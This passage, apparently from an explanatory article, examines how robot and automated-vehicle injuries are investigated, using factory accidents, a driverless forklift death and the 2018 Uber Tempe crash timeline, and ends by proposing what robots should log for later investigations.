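| Question | Answer so far |
|---|---|
| Could a sensor detect a person there? | The sensors were for boxes, and no account mentions one for people |
| Did it register anything? | Probably the box he was holding, judging by the video |
| How did the software classify it? | A presence sensor would have provided nothing to classify |
| What did the controller do? | It either ran its normal lifting cycle or malfunctioned |
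| Had anyone bypassed a guard? | Unknown; no account describes a fence or a gate switch |

Blaming human error doesn't answer the last question either. The man may have made a mistake by carrying a box up to the robot, but someone also has to explain why the arm had power while he was within its reach.

### Machines that restart with someone inside

Another man died four days after an accident at a food factory in Goseong on 21 September 2026. Someone had restarted a machine while he was still inside it. A report in the Korean newspaper Seoul Shinmun gives different details from *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* ("Robot restarted with worker still there; worker in his 40s dies") by 설 (2026).

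| Detail | Seoul Shinmun | 설 |
|---|---|---|
| Time | About 11:45 a.m. | About 11:59 a.m. |
| Machine's job | Detecting products and pressing them into packaging | Loading export goods onto pallets, in a test |
| What the man was doing | Checking the stopped robot from underneath with a colleague | Tidying goods on a pallet after workers had orders to leave |
| Why the machine restarted | The colleague came out first and thought he had followed | Nobody noticed that he was still inside |
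| Official order to stop work | The day of the accident | 25 September, the day he died |

The differences affect what the factory should change. In the first account, one colleague made a wrong assumption about another. In the second, the factory had a procedure for clearing the area but no effective check that everyone had left. Neither account mentions a sensor that could detect a person inside the machine. Police and the labour ministry are still investigating.

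Preventing this kind of accident doesn't require the robot to recognise people. *재해사례연구 기계분야* ("Accident case study: machinery") describes a death in the same province in 2002. A robot that moved parts between presses had stopped, and a worker went in to check a proximity sensor. Nobody had cut the main power, and the robot suddenly moved and knocked his head against part of the press. The study recommends locking the main switch in the off position, putting up a fence, and fitting a gate switch that stops the robot when someone enters. If each person who goes in puts their own padlock on the main switch, nobody can restart the machine until everyone has come out.

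People sometimes get around such guards. According to Hackaday's *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood*, the Japanese maintenance worker Kenji Urada died in 1981 after climbing over a fence that would have cut the robot's power if he had opened it.

A machine can also restart at the wrong moment even when its sensor is working. In December 2015, a driverless forklift killed a 45-year-old man at a water-bottling plant in Washington State. eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018) gives the investigators' preliminary account. The forklift stopped and sounded an alarm because a strip of torn plastic had entered its sensor's field. The man probably bent or knelt under the raised forks to remove the plastic, which put him outside the field. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift resumed its task and the forks came down on him.

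The manual required workers to press the emergency stop first, and the man apparently hadn't done so. But the forklift's program also let it move whenever the sensor field was empty, even though the field didn't cover the space under the forks. A kitchen robot would make the same error if it stopped for a toddler and set off again as soon as the toddler crawled out of view.

### The Uber collision, second by second

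The Uber collision of 2018 is much better documented because investigators had the car's logs. On the night of 18 March, a Volvo SUV driven by Uber's test software hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had a lidar (a laser scanner), eight radars and eleven cameras, and its software reported no sensor failures on the trip. The NTSB's final report describes how the software classified her and the path it predicted for her.

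| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between standing still and the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | None |
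| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Holds back from braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |

The car was travelling at about 44 mph for most of this time. It was approaching a planned right turn, which was the main reason it had slowed to 39 mph when it hit her. These timings also correct the earliest official ones. Urbanism Next's *Preliminary Report Highway HWY18MH010* puts the first detection at about 6 seconds before impact and the decision that emergency braking was needed at 1.3 seconds before impact.

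The sensors clearly registered the woman, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. The wrong labels don't fully explain the collision, since a car should also brake for a bicycle that is crossing its path. The more serious fault was that the software discarded an object's tracking history whenever its label changed, so it couldn't work out that she was walking across the road towards the car's path. After relabelling an object, it usually assumed that the object was standing still or, if the new label was a vehicle or bicycle, that it would travel along its lane.

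The software also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its human operators to watch for them.

At 2.5 seconds before impact, the car was about 47 m from her. We calculate that it could have stopped in about 42 m without exceeding its own braking limits, so the software could still have prevented the collision if it had predicted that she would keep walking.

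By 1.2 seconds before impact, the controller's rules had become the main problem. Uber had capped braking at 7 m/s² and its rate of increase at 5 m/s³. When avoiding a collision required more than this, the software delayed braking for one second to avoid reacting to false alarms and to let the operator take over. It didn't alert her during that second. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to reduce the impact.

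Even without the one-second wait, we estimate that the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 mph because its braking built up so slowly. Uber later raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³, which would have reduced the impact speed to a little over 20 mph.

Two other safeguards were missing. Uber's system automatically switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes couldn't prioritise between their commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one. The remaining operator was looking down, towards where she had put her phone, until about a second before impact.

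The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management among the contributing factors. A database that records only the probable cause would list this as distraction, although the logs also show a serious failure to classify and track a person.

Uber's revised software keeps an object's history when its label changes and allows for people crossing the road anywhere. The kitchen robot should do the same. If its label for something beside the counter changes from "bag" to "dog" to "child", it should keep the same track and speed estimate.

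### Robots in homes and public places

Injuries outside workplaces rarely get such a detailed investigation, but the first question can still be useful. Many robot lawnmowers detect an obstacle only when they bump into it. In tests with dead hedgehogs, mowers had to touch the animals to detect them. The distance between the mower's edge and its blades may therefore do more to protect a child's foot than any recognition software. Bumpers are even less useful for detecting soft things such as hair, which doesn't push back hard enough to trigger them. In 2015, a robot vacuum in South Korea reportedly sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor.

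In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow gripped a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Chess officials said he had made his move too soon. If the arm was just moving to a programmed square and closing its gripper, it didn't mistake his finger for a chess piece. A limit on the gripping force could have protected him regardless of what the robot detected.

A video from June 2026 shows a humanoid robot in a clown wig kicking a child in the stomach during a performance. Futurism says the robot appears to be a Unitree G1 and, citing Shanghai Daily, that the incident happened in Xinjiang, in north-west China, and caused no serious injury. It also says, without giving a source, that the robot was under remote control. If it was, a person chose the movement, so the kick is not evidence that the robot misperceived the child. An investigator should still ask whether anything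 on the robot could have blocked the operator's command when a child was within reach.

Futurism also describes a G1 that lost its balance at another show earlier in the year and hit a man in the nose while thrashing on the ground. The fall suggests a problem with balance or with how close the crowd stood, but it doesn't show what the robot detected.

### What the official counts can show

Hackaday reports at least 61 robot-related deaths in the United States between 1992 and 2015. The figure is second-hand and does not show how many of those robots had sensors that could detect people.

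The official data would not easily provide that breakdown. Robot injuries have no standard classification code, and injury databases lack details of how each one happened, according to *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations* (Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, 2019), written for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US government's workplace safety research agency. Investigators in Washington State search records for keywords to find cases.

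The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety law, publishes descriptions of individual accidents. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* repeats one from March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor inside a robot cell, had the operator restart the equipment, and watched two cycles. During the third, he entered one robot's area and the robot struck him. The description mentions a sensor but doesn't specify whether any sensor was there to detect people, so a keyword search could wrongly count this as a perception failure.

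South Korea has more detailed figures, reported by The Asia Business Daily. Industrial robots there injured 355 people between 2011 and 2020, 29 of them fatally. In 187 cases (53%) the machine caught or trapped someone, and 121 (34%) were collisions. These categories describe only the physical event, so a robot with no sensors and a robot that classified a person as a box could both appear under "caught".

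Japanese records have the same gap. Shizuoka Labour Bureau's *死亡災害発生状況(1月把握分)* (2026) describes a temporary worker who leaned between a transfer robot and a welding fixture in June 2025 to check the equipment. The robot trapped the worker, who died the following January. The bureau coded the accident as "caught" and the cause as "industrial robot", and didn't mention sensors in its short description.

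None of these sources can therefore show what share of robot injuries came from perception errors. Even in individual cases, the evidence is rarely good enough to identify such an error. Of the eight deaths involving industrial robots or automated vehicles described in this section, only the Uber case has records establishing that software misclassified a person. The forklift's sensor probably didn't cover the place where the man was, and the 2023 Goseong case is unresolved. In the other five, people entered or remained within reach of a machine, and the accounts don't describe a sensor meant to detect them. The eight cases were chosen because someone wrote about them, so they aren't a representative sample, and one in eight is not an estimate of the true share.

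### The logs that would settle it

A builder can make later investigations much easier by recording the evidence for each question.

| Question | What the robot should record |
|---|---|
| Could a sensor detect a person there? | The robot's position, which sensors were working, and the area each one covered |
| Did it register anything? | Original images and scans from before and after the contact |
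| How did the software classify it? | Every possible detection with its score, and every change of label |
| What did the controller do? | The belief, the planner's instruction, the motor commands, and the measured speed and force |
| Had anyone bypassed a guard? | The state of every gate switch and safety filter, and whether a person or the software was in control |

All of these records need timestamps from the same clock, because the order of events within a second mattered in the Uber case. The robot should also store its software version and settings, including the confidence threshold.

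It is easy to leave possible detections below the threshold out of the log. If the kitchen robot saves only the detections it reports to the planner, the shoe that scored 0.4 will be missing. An investigator might then conclude that the detector found nothing and recommend a better camera, when a lower threshold would have helped.

The recording has to start well before the injury, since the robot may have looked behind the counter several minutes earlier. Ten minutes of video from two cameras, at 5 megabits a second each, takes up about 750 megabytes, which is easy to store. The robot can keep overwriting the oldest data and save a permanent copy after a hard stop or an unexpected force.

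That trigger fails in some of the most important cases. If the detector misses a child and the hot pan only brushes the child's arm, the robot may register nothing unusual and overwrite the recording. The owner needs a button that saves the recording, and the robot should keep recordings of trips with hot pans for at least a day in case nobody presses the button right away. Because the recordings show a family at home, they should stay encrypted on the robot unless the household or an official investigator needs them.

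A second source of data can show whether the robot's own logs are accurate. Uber supplied most of the data in the Tempe investigation, but NTSB compared Uber's speed measurements with those from the Volvo's separate recorders and found that they agreed. The Volvo's recorders covered only 8 to 15 seconds, and the one for the car's driver-assistance systems had no data on those systems because Uber's software had switched them off. In a home, a wall camera could provide a similar check.

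With the original sensor data, investigators can rerun the same software, changing one thing at a time, such as the confidence threshold. This shows how the detector would have responded to the same images, but not how the child would have moved if the robot had slowed down. Volvo's 20 variations were one way to allow for that uncertainty. Investigators should also restage the scene with a dummy of the child's size and posture, because detectors miss children more often than adults. They should repeat the test enough times to learn whether the failure is rare or happens on most trips.
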